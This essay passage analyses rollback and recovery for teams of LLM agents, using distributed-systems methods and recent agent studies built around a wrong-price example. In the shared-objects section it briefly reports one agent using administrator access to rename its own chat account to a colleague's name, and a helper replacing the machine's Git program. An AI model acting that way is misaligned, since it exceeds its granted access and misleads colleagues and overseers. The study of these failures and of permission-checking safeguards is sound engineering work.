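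The channel can also be physical. A furnace controller detects a fire and sends a warning. A monitor then reports that the fire is out, after which the controller detects a second fire and sends another warning. If the monitor's report arrives last, its recipient will wrongly believe that nothing is burning.

For the factory, Cheriton and Skeen proposed putting a version number on each batch's record and including it in the announcements. Any recipient could then sort the announcements, so ordered delivery would be unnecessary.

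In *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism*, Birman answered that ordering was meant as a baseline to which programs could add stronger guarantees, and that examples with external channels did not make the baseline worthless. According to MIT CSAIL (2013), Birman also thought the network should spare developers from working out their own ordering needs. In *Building Secure and Reliable Network Applications* (1995), he accepted that programs differ in the ordering they need and recommended systems that let designers choose.

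Birman's defence works better for delivery than for rollback. A delivery order is still useful if it misses some connections, but a recovery system that misses one leaves an orphan running and treats it as sound. Version numbers help only if the ordering agent records which version it read and somebody tells it when that version has been withdrawn.

Cheriton and Skeen admitted in a footnote that their approach could fail if someone passed on unfinished changes outside the system. They expected this to be rare, except in cases such as very long design transactions, where people might have to sort out the inconsistencies themselves. Agents that work on shared files for hours resemble those long transactions.

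### Agents in one workspace

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without helper agents working at the same time. Reviewers found 804 coordination problems in 650 of the parallel runs. The largest group, 267 problems, involved shared files or a shared environment. In 213 of these, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating, and in the other 54 an agent changed something else that others were using.

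In one run, two helpers each deleted and recreated the folder `/tmp/t1` for their own test data, and one of them then continued with the other's data without noticing. In another run, a helper replaced the machine's copy of Git, the version-control program, and later commands used the altered copy. No agent sent a message in either case, so a recovery system that tracks messages would have missed the work that relied on the changed folder or program.

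These counts show how parallel work goes wrong, but they don't measure how often it ruins a result, because agents sometimes noticed a collision and repaired it. They also come from single runs with models chosen in July 2026.

An error can spread much further through shared objects than through a temporary folder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a web address. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent from a checkpoint would leave the account renamed, and anyone who later looked up Alex Turner could write to the wrong account.

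Notes and shared memory also spread influence over time. Ding and colleagues warn that a false note written in one session can take effect long after that session ends. They add that the content of a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, so a summary of a withdrawn note becomes an orphan too.

### Treating a file as a process

The formal fix is to treat every shared object as a process, so that a write is a message to the object and a read is a message from it. Jefferson's rule for shared files in Time Warp does this for simulations, and the same method works equally well for a database record, a web page or a notes file.

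Suppose the quotes file starts at version 1, without a price, and a shipping agent also uses it:

| Time | Event | Equivalent message | Version of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The pricing agent writes 40 dollars | Pricing agent to file | 2 |
| 10:05 | The shipping agent adds a delivery address | Shipping agent to file | 3 |
| 10:10 | The ordering agent reads the file | File to ordering agent | 3 |

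The supervisor restores the pricing agent to 9:00. The agent's write at 10:00 is now an orphan message, so the file has to go back to version 1. Version 1 predates the ordering agent's read at 10:10, so that agent is an orphan and has to return to a state from before the read.

The shipping agent's message is now in transit. If the agent wrote the address without reading the rest of the file, the system can add the address to the restored file and the agent keeps its work.

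The earlier methods then apply to files without any change. Each saved version is a checkpoint of the file, and dependency vectors can include an entry for the file. A file also satisfies piecewise determinism, because the writes and their order fully determine its contents. But the domino effect can also occur. Two agents that take turns reading and editing one notes file are exchanging messages in both directions, and if they save their own states at unlucky moments, they can force each other to roll back, as P and Q did.

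### Speculator

Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005), in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, built this kind of tracking into the Linux kernel to make programs faster. A program that uses files on a remote server often has to wait while the server confirms that a local copy is up to date. Their system, Speculator, saves the process's state, guesses that the copy is current and lets the program continue. If the guess is wrong, the process returns to the saved state.

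By then, other processes may have used its results, so Speculator tracks which guesses each process and each file depends on. It follows two rules:

- When a process changes an object, the object also depends on the process's unconfirmed guesses.
- When a process observes an object, the process also depends on the object's unconfirmed guesses.

Every affected object has an undo log, a list of the changes to it with the information needed to reverse them. In this example, processes A and B write to the same file while waiting for the server to confirm separate guesses:

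| Event | A depends on | File depends on | B depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes guess 1 and B makes guess 2 | 1 | none | 2 |
| A writes to the file | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B writes to the file | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

If guess 1 is wrong, A returns to its checkpoint and the kernel undoes both writes. B returns to a checkpoint taken at its own write and writes again. B depends on guess 1 even though it only wrote to the file, because a write also gives the writer information, such as whether it had permission. Nightingale and colleagues found only one operation that changed an object without observing it. By this standard, the shipping agent in the earlier example would probably become an orphan too.

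Speculator tracks files, pipes, signals and some other connections between processes, and programs need no changes to use it. It holds back output to the screen and network until the server has confirmed the guesses that output depends on, which is a form of output commit.

In tests with a standard network file system, building the Apache web server took half as long with Speculator, and a fourteenth as long when each round trip to the server took an extra 30 milliseconds. To measure the cost of wrong guesses, Nightingale and colleagues filled the local copies of source files with garbage, so that any build that used them would fail. Even with every local copy out of date, the build succeeded and was 31% faster than without Speculator, compared with 30% when every copy was current. The 758 bad files caused 362 rollbacks, because a single rollback often dealt with several of them.

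### False dependencies and missing ones

Nightingale and colleagues had to exempt some objects from their rules. One was the shared record in which the disk's file system counts free blocks. Any process that adds a block to a file changes the count, and most other file operations read the record, so under the rules almost every process using the disk would soon have depended on some process's guess. The exemption was safe because programs themselves rarely look at the record and the kernel can reverse changes to the count in any order.

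A notes file that every agent reads would create the same problem, and it could not be exempted as easily, because an agent can act on any sentence in it. Tracking units smaller than a file would help. *Claim Plane* (2026) lets coding agents declare the files, regions, functions or data formats they plan to change. If each line of the quotes file were tracked separately, an agent that read only the delivery address would not have to roll back when the price changed. But smaller units make it easier to miss a real dependency, for example when one function relies on another in a different region.

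Reads are harder to track than writes. Git records who committed each version of a file but not who read it. An agent's harness can log each use of its file-reading tool, but one command that runs a test suite may open hundreds of files that the command doesn't name. For example, every command that ran the altered copy of Git depended on a file that no agent had chosen to read. The kernel handles all these accesses and could record them, but its record wouldn't show which ones affected the agent's decisions.

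Some objects can't be tracked. When a process tried to use something Speculator couldn't track, such as a file system without support for it, Speculator made the process wait until the server had confirmed its guesses. It also made any process wait if it could write to memory shared with other processes, so multithreaded programs couldn't proceed on unconfirmed guesses. Waiting is always safe, and these waits were short because the server's answer confirmed or refuted each guess. An agent can't simply wait before using something untracked, because no server can confirm that a price is right, and the agent's mistake may take hours to appear.

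Speculator also kept wrong guesses inside one computer, because the file server checked the guesses behind each change before making it. Other computers therefore never read data that Speculator might withdraw. A shared database can check that a price is a number, but it can't check that the agent read the currency correctly.

People who use the same files are part of the outside world. If a supervisor reads the wrong price and adds a comment approving it, the system can remove the comment but can't change what the supervisor now believes. If it recorded the read, it can still tell the supervisor that the price has changed.

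### A private copy for each agent

The usual alternative is to prevent agents from reading each other's unfinished work. Each agent gets its own working copy and its own branch, a separate line of versions in Git, and merges its changes into the main version when it finishes. Until the merge, a supervisor can discard the branch without orphaning agents that work only from the main version. The merge replaces many unrecorded reads and writes with one recorded event.

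*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends separate copies of the project, strict ownership of files or letting only one session write. It lists what separate copies still share, including Git's own records and the project's plugins. On most systems, if a user tells one session not to ask again before running a command, the approval applies in every copy. Separate copies would not have prevented the collisions over `/tmp/t1` or the replaced Git program, because both were outside the project, so those agents needed separate containers or machines.

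Separation postpones conflicts until the merge. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a merge) from AI agents on GitHub. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's. When researchers replayed 716 pairs of overlapping requests, 167 (23%) had textual conflicts. They deliberately over-represented pairs from different agent products, so the figure doesn't estimate the overall rate.

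Pairs from different products conflicted 41.7% of the time, and pairs from the same product 19.8%. Much of this gap may reflect which projects use several products. In 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, the counts were 26 and 17, a difference that could be chance. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 84% of the files in conflict were source code, although people commonly expect dependency lists to cause most conflicts.

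Git detects conflicts only where edits overlap. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, one helper wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Their edits were in separate files and didn't overlap, but mismatches like this caused nine failures when the main agent first tested the parts together. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) tries to catch such problems earlier by keeping all the agents in one workspace, where a manager program handles every file operation and tracks versions to detect collisions. Agents are also asked to leave comments explaining what their code is for, since version tracking can't detect incompatible assumptions.

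Agents that can't see each other's work may also repeat it. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave agents a shared log of how they claimed and divided tasks, and the share of work that only repeated a teammate's fell from 78% to zero. The log showed several kinds of collision that were invisible in the pull request history, so a recovery system can't rely on that history alone.

After a merge, the dependencies return. If the pricing agent's branch is merged into the main version and other agents start new branches from that version, withdrawing the merge makes their work suspect. Git's history shows which branches contain the merge, which a shared folder cannot do. But a merge in Git is usually withdrawn by adding a new change that reverses it, and this removes only the merged text, not any code that other agents have since written to fit it.

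## 2026: rolling back one agent among several

To withdraw one agent's work, a system has to find everyone who has used it. Suppose four agents work for a company that sells equipment. A finds prices, B prepares quotes, C writes to customers, and D independently updates a catalogue. Messages arrive within seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | All four agents save a checkpoint |
| 10:05 | A sends B a list of products |
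| 10:08 | B saves |
| 10:09 | B asks A for the price of one product |
| 10:10 | A saves |
| 10:12 | A misreads a currency and settles on 40 dollars |
| 10:14 | A sends B the price |
| 10:18 | B saves |
| 10:20 | B writes the price into a shared quotes file |
| 10:22 | C saves |
| 10:25 | C reads the file |
| 10:30 | C emails the price to a customer |
| 10:40 | A supervisor finds the mistake |

The supervisor wants to remove the mistake of 10:12 and whatever rests on it, and keep everything else.

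### How far each agent goes back

Suppose first that the system has only the checkpoints. A's last checkpoint before the mistake is from 10:10, before it sent the price. B's 10:18 checkpoint records the price as received, so B has to go back to 10:08. At that point B has not yet asked its 10:09 question, which A's 10:10 checkpoint records as received, so A has to go back to 10:00. Now A has not yet sent the 10:05 product list, which B's 10:08 checkpoint records as received, so B has to go back to 10:00 too.

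Both agents lost all their work because of a harmless question from B. That question and A's price message form a zigzag cycle through A's 10:10 checkpoint, so recovery from checkpoints alone could not have used that checkpoint. If A had saved at 10:07 instead, A could have restarted from 10:07 and B from 10:08.

If the system treats the quotes file as a process, B's rollback also undoes the 10:20 write. The file returns to its earlier version, and C, which read the file at 10:25, returns to its 10:22 checkpoint. D has exchanged nothing with the others, so it keeps working.

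Suppose the system has recorded every model reply, tool result and message. A restores its 10:10 checkpoint and replays the log to just before 10:12. B restores its 10:08 checkpoint and replays to just before the price arrived at 10:14. During the replay, B sends its question again word for word, and A discards the copy. C stops just before it read the file. Each agent keeps everything it did before the error reached it.

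| | Checkpoints alone | Recorded outputs | Recorded outputs, tracking messages but not files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resumes from | 10:00 | Just before 10:12 | Just before 10:12 |
| B resumes from | 10:00 | Just before 10:14 | Just before 10:14 |
| Quotes file | Version from before 10:20 | Version from before 10:20 | Keeps the wrong price |
| C resumes from | 10:22 | Just before 10:25 | Keeps working with the wrong price |
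| D | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Work lost | 98 minutes | 69 minutes | 54 minutes |

The approach in the last column loses the least work only because it fails to roll back C, which got the price through a hidden channel. With C missed, nobody would tell the customer either.

No method can recall the email, so once A has found the right price, the company has to compensate with a second email correcting the first. But C's restored state has no trace of the first email, so a record of it must survive C's rollback. Otherwise, C would send a new quote as if it were the only one.

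### A person edits the file

Suppose a sales manager opened the quotes file at 10:28 and added a delivery date. Restoring the version from before 10:20 would delete the date, and the system can't roll back and rerun the manager. It should remove B's change and reapply the manager's, as Git can do when two changes touch different lines.

This is safe only if the date doesn't depend on the price. If the manager had added a 10% discount, that edit would also be on its own line, but the manager may have chosen the discount after seeing 40 dollars. The file doesn't show the reason, so somebody has to ask the manager. A tool that protects hand-edited files by skipping them, as Hermes does by default, would keep both the manager's edit and the wrong price. No agent read the file after 10:28, so the edit itself has not affected any other agent.

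### Saving the whole team together

Coordinated checkpoints would have prevented the domino effect here too. If all four agents had saved together every ten minutes, A, B and C could have gone back to 10:10, when no message was in transit. C would have lost 30 minutes instead of 18. D would also have lost 30 minutes in a system that restores every agent, but Koo and Toueg's method would not have rolled D back. The checkpoints from 10:20 and 10:30 would have included the error, so the team would have needed to keep older ones.

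Frameworks such as LangGraph already save team-wide checkpoints within one workflow. This becomes difficult when the agents run under different frameworks or belong to different companies, because no single operator can make them all save or restore. Restoring a team-wide checkpoint also cannot unsend an email that an agent has already sent.

### Holding back effects until they pass a check

The customer would not have received the wrong price if the email had been held back. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent's file changes go into a private copy, which the agent can read, and its outgoing messages go into an outbox. The system also records which earlier results went into each later one, for example that a chat message came from a summary of a log file.

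At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes, the outgoing messages, the path behind each of them and the agent's permissions together. If they pass, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages; otherwise, it discards both.

This goes further than output commit because it checks whether the output should be sent at all. Checking a whole task can reveal problems that no single action shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each action looks reasonable, but the message may include the key.

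Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows in which an unprotected agent always committed a forbidden effect. Defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14 of these effects in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so this result doesn't predict how it would perform against other kinds. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

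Cordon rolled back in a median of 4 milliseconds over 15 trials, because it only had to discard the private copy. The task could resume every time. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, mostly because they ignore files that Git doesn't track, and the task could never resume. Adding Git's cleaning command fixed this in 12 of 15 trials. It failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

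Cordon enforces nine rules, including that secrets must not reach unauthorised recipients and that untrusted input must not justify changes to sensitive files. A price of 40 dollars breaks none of them, so Cordon would probably have released C's email. A further check comparing the price with the supplier's quote would have helped, as would treating the team's whole job as one transaction that stayed open past 10:40. Longer transactions catch more errors but delay every output and hide the agents' work from outsiders for longer.

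Cordon's guarantees also don't extend beyond its boundary. It either blocks tools whose effects it can't observe or records that those effects have crossed the boundary. Once a message has left, Cordon can only keep the records needed for an audit or for compensation. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message that may already have been sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### Offsetting what has already happened

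*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) plans the compensation in advance by adapting the saga, a method that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for long database transactions in 1987. Every step *T*ᵢ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ. If the third step fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁.

In the travel example, the steps book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the first flight. It also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which, so it can cancel and replan only the affected part of the trip. For each step, it stores the details needed to cancel it, such as confirmation numbers and deadlines. Storing these outside the agents matters because a model may lose track of them in a long conversation.

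Compensating for a booked trip doesn't undo all its effects. The airline may keep a fee, and other agents could see the hotel booking and act on it while it existed. Chang and Geng accept this weaker isolation so that long tasks don't have to lock everything they use. In the case of the wrong price, C's compensating step would be the correcting email. If the customer had already placed an order, the company would need a further step, which may not exist.

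Of the systems discussed here, SagaLLM comes closest to a team-wide checkpoint. When an unexpected event disrupts a plan, it returns all participants to the last saved state before replanning. But the participants in its tests were people in a schedule, such as relatives travelling to a Thanksgiving dinner, and the system restored its own record of their locations and plans rather than running agents.

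Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models on planning problems in March 2025. In one problem, friends had to reach a wedding by 3:00 p.m., and at 1:00 p.m. an accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 sent Pat to the airport at 1:00, although Pat had arrived there at 12:40. It had rewritten an action that had already happened, and a restored agent could make the same mistake. SagaLLM avoids this by keeping completed actions in a log that replanning can't change.

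The results are individual schedules, not success rates over many runs, and they come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also describe the schedule from another model, o1, as feasible. No test cancelled a real booking, so the results show that models can lose track of what has already happened but provide little evidence of how reliably agents can compensate.

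### Choosing restore points by meaning

Before restoring an agent, a system can check whether anyone has already acted on its output. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the second picks a time and sends the invitations. The system then discovers that the first subtask used an out-of-date calendar. It can easily restore and rerun that subtask alone, but the invitations may refer to a time that no correct run would propose. In the terms used here, the second subtask has become an orphan.

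DART makes four decisions after a failure:

1. It identifies the exact subtask that failed, such as the second of three bookings. If it can't identify one, it reruns the whole task.
2. It considers only restore points that people have reviewed beforehand, where the subtask has reached a meaningful stage. A point where the user still has to choose a time slot would not qualify.
3. It looks only at checkpoints that belong to the failed subtask.
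4. It picks the latest checkpoint that doesn't undo output other finished work has used, and doesn't cross an outside effect that the rules say can't be rolled back.

If no checkpoint qualifies, DART reruns the whole task instead of rolling back locally. In the case of the wrong price, it would probably not roll back A alone, because B and C have used the price. Classical recovery would also roll back the orphans, while DART avoids creating them.

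Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, form-filling and diagnosis tasks in which later work already depended on earlier results. Restoring the failed subtask to its start never succeeded in these cases. DART always succeeded and repeated a median of one or two actions, compared with 16 to 29 for rerunning the whole task. A version built on LangGraph's checkpoints failed the form-filling case. In a wider check of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the researchers found no unsafe rollbacks or unnecessary blocks.

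The tests injected visible failures, such as errors and timeouts, and DART doesn't check for silent mistakes like A's. People also have to write and review the restore points for each kind of task, so the method suits a form with known stages better than open-ended work. Yang and colleagues call rerunning the whole task safe but wasteful, but it is safe only if the system can also withdraw the first invitations or recognise the new ones as duplicates. Otherwise, everybody gets a second invitation.

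Restoring a checkpoint can also go wrong when only one agent is involved. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. If a later step crashes, a system that restores the newest checkpoint brings back the rejected edit exactly. B's 10:18 checkpoint is just as easy to restore, but it contains the wrong price.

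Zhang and Liu argue that the system has to approve the saved state and the next action together, or refuse to continue. For example, an approved document may be a good place to restart from, but the system shouldn't then repeat a payment that may already have gone through. In 24 small tests with files, they showed that an agent could restore a rejected version exactly, repair it and finish successfully. Neither the restored file nor the final result showed that the agent had started from the wrong version. The tests supplied the rules for which versions were acceptable, so they don't show how a system could work out those rules on its own.

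### Redoing only what the error touched

Rolling B back to 10:14 removes everything B did afterwards, including work unrelated to the price. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed *REVISE* to keep such work when users change their instructions while a workflow is running, but a corrected price can count as a change too.

REVISE records which data each step reads, in enough detail that a change to a plan's budget affects the steps that read the budget but not those that read only the plan's title. It also records which data decided what the workflow did next. When a piece of data changes, REVISE finds the steps that read it and every step that depends on those. It stops the affected steps that are running, doesn't start those that are waiting, and redoes those that have finished. Unaffected steps continue, and their results are kept.

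A step may read the changed data after REVISE has made this decision, so REVISE checks every result again before making it final and holds back the step's outside effects until then.

Across 15,939 test runs, REVISE never released an outdated result. On LangGraph workflows, it made 56% fewer model calls than starting again and 44% fewer than redoing everything after the earliest conflict. On a second framework, the reductions were 41% and 31%. But the median LangGraph workflow finished only 5.9% sooner than it did when everything after the conflict was redone, because the slowest chain of steps often still had to run. The reduction in calls made more difference on overloaded servers.

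The benefit also depends on how much of the work is independent. Qi and colleagues read 20 real changes of instruction in coding sessions. In ten, the agent would mostly have had to redo everything after a certain point, and in three, the change affected a whole chain of steps or the entire task. Only six appeared to leave a separate branch untouched. The researchers chose the sessions to show variety, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each type is.

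Records of what each step read are the main requirement. In all 48 test cases without detailed records, REVISE fell back to a full restart. The agents in this section's example would probably do little better. B has one growing conversation rather than separate steps with declared inputs, and every model call B made after 10:14 included the wrong price. By the conservative rule that Johnson and Zwaenepoel used, all of B's later work depends on that price. Splitting B's job into steps that each receive only the data they need would make finer recovery possible but would give each step less context. REVISE doesn't handle crashes, and irreversible effects still need separate treatment.

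### Checking a restore before it happens

A restored agent can break a rule it obeyed the first time. Suppose an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, and merges that branch into its current work. The restored state contains neither the approval nor the payment, so a system that relies on that state may ask for a second approval or let the agent buy from L as well.

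Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give an algorithm that decides whether such a change is safe before it takes effect. (A fork splits the agent's work into alternative branches.) The algorithm doesn't trust the agent's own account. It uses a record that the agent can't alter, containing four kinds of information:

- the structure of the task and the results that must remain possible
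- which calls refer to the same real action
- what the system has already authorised, and how far each call has got
- which rules apply to calls that overlap with the change

The algorithm lists every order in which the remaining calls could finish the task without breaking the policy, given what has already happened. It then removes any order that could leave a required result with no permitted way to finish. If a required result has no orders left, the system rejects the change and produces a proof that others can check. Otherwise, the system may allow any of the remaining orders but no others.

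Suppose the laptop agent has its approval but hasn't paid anyone, and asks to fork into two branches, one for each supplier. The policy lets it pay either L or R and then have the laptop shipped, but not pay both. Each branch has a permitted way to finish, so the system accepts the fork. If the policy ruled out R, the system would reject the request instead of quietly dropping R. The school may still want that choice, so narrowing the plan can be unsafe even if every remaining step is allowed.

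Two plans that are each safe can also be unsafe to combine. For example, a company may normally approve a software release before deploying it, but in an emergency deploy first and report afterwards. The system has to reject a workflow that must keep both plans possible until the agent approves or reports. If the agent may deploy first, it can finish the normal plan only by approving afterwards, which the policy forbids. If it may not deploy first, the emergency plan is impossible.

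Zheng and colleagues proved that the check is exact, so it never rejects a change that some set of rules could make safe. They also proved that every exact check needs all four kinds of information. For example, the wording of a restored call to "approve purchase 42" doesn't show whether it repeats the old approval or asks for a new one. They used the proof assistant Lean to check the proofs for the algorithm and the rules it enforces, and ran 19 tests on tasks with 2 to 128 possible results.

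These guarantees require every tool call to pass through the trusted system, and someone has to write the policy and the required results. The check may also become slow for tasks with many parallel calls, since ten calls that can run in any order have more than 3.6 million possible sequences.

In the quotes example, C's rerun would reach the call that emails the customer. The record would show that this is the same action as the 10:30 email, so the system would return the old result instead of sending a second email. To send a correction, the system would have to treat it as a new action, and the policy would have to allow it. The algorithm could not have detected the wrong price, because it checks whether the agent is allowed to act, not whether the agent is right.

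### Withdrawing a delivered message

Time Warp can cancel any message, even after the receiver has used it, but the protocols that connect AI agents can't. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a client can cancel a task in progress, but trying to cancel a finished task returns an error. The receiving agent may also answer a simple request with a single message instead of creating a task, which leaves nothing to cancel.

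The protocol has no operation for withdrawing a message. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, which documents an earlier form of the protocol, states that clients can only send messages or receive them as a stream, and cannot get, update or delete them. The version 1 reference, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, describes cancellation only for tasks in progress.

Protocols for tools and editors have similar limits. In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), which connects agents to tools, a sender may cancel only a request it believes is still in progress, and the receiver may ignore the cancellation if the work is finished. In the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client cancels by closing the connection that would carry the response or by sending a notice that identifies the request. The Agent Client Protocol (2026), which links coding agents to editors,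 lets either side ask to cancel an outstanding request.

These operations stop unfinished work, but they don't remove information that an agent has already received. If A and B were A2A agents from different companies, A could only send another message asking B to disregard the price. If the task had finished, A would have to start a new one to send that message, because A2A rejects messages to finished tasks. B's response would depend on its model, and the old price would stay in B's context.

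A2A gives every message an identifier, which a withdrawal could refer to. But to act on it, the receiver would need to keep old states, know which work followed from the message, and pass the withdrawal on to anyone it had told. Agents are opaque to each other in A2A, so A can't see B's memory, tools or plans, and has no way to find out that C read B's file.

### Repairing forward

The supervisor could correct the price and continue instead of rolling anyone back. A tells B the right price, B changes one line in the file, and C writes to the customer. Nobody loses any work, and the manager's edit stays. This forward repair needs no checkpoints or logs of model replies, and it works even with agents that can't restore an earlier state.

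But to repair forward, the supervisor still has to find out which agents used the price, as in a rollback, and also what each one did with it. Suppose B chose a cheap delivery service because the order was under 50 dollars. Correcting the price in the file doesn't change that choice, and the reason for it may be forgotten. If B instead rolls back to 10:14 and receives the right price, it chooses again using that price. After a forward repair, the wrong price also stays in the agents' contexts, where it can mislead them again.

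A rerun after rollback can go wrong in new ways. If B wrote a good covering letter after 10:14, its model may write a worse one the second time.

The best direct comparison comes from *AgentRewind*, which tested recovery on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that could rewind finished more tasks than agents that only continued forward, and did better than agents that restarted from the beginning with notes on their earlier attempts. Agents that only continued forward stopped making progress earliest.

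These results favour rollback for a single agent whose effects are all in its own files, but they apply less well to a team. Rewinding did not undo anyone else's work, and there were no customers or managers to consider. The agent also found out about errors much sooner than the supervisor did, because the tests showed which requirement it had failed each time it submitted its work.

Choosing where to rewind can also be difficult. In 37 of 88 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compared with human labels, the error began before the step that people marked as the decisive mistake, so a rollback to just before that step would have kept the error. According to the study, checks that don't depend on rollback could have caught most of the failures. For example, independent reviewers could read the evidence the agents ignored, or agents could compare their beliefs with the actual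 state of the files and services. These checks make either kind of recovery easier because fewer agents have used an error if it is caught early.

A team can combine methods. In the example, A and B are good candidates for rollback if the system has recorded their outputs, because both reasoned from the wrong price for almost half an hour. It is better to repair the file forward, since that keeps the manager's edit. C did little with the price except email it to the customer, and it now has to explain the mistake, which is easier if it still remembers writing the email.
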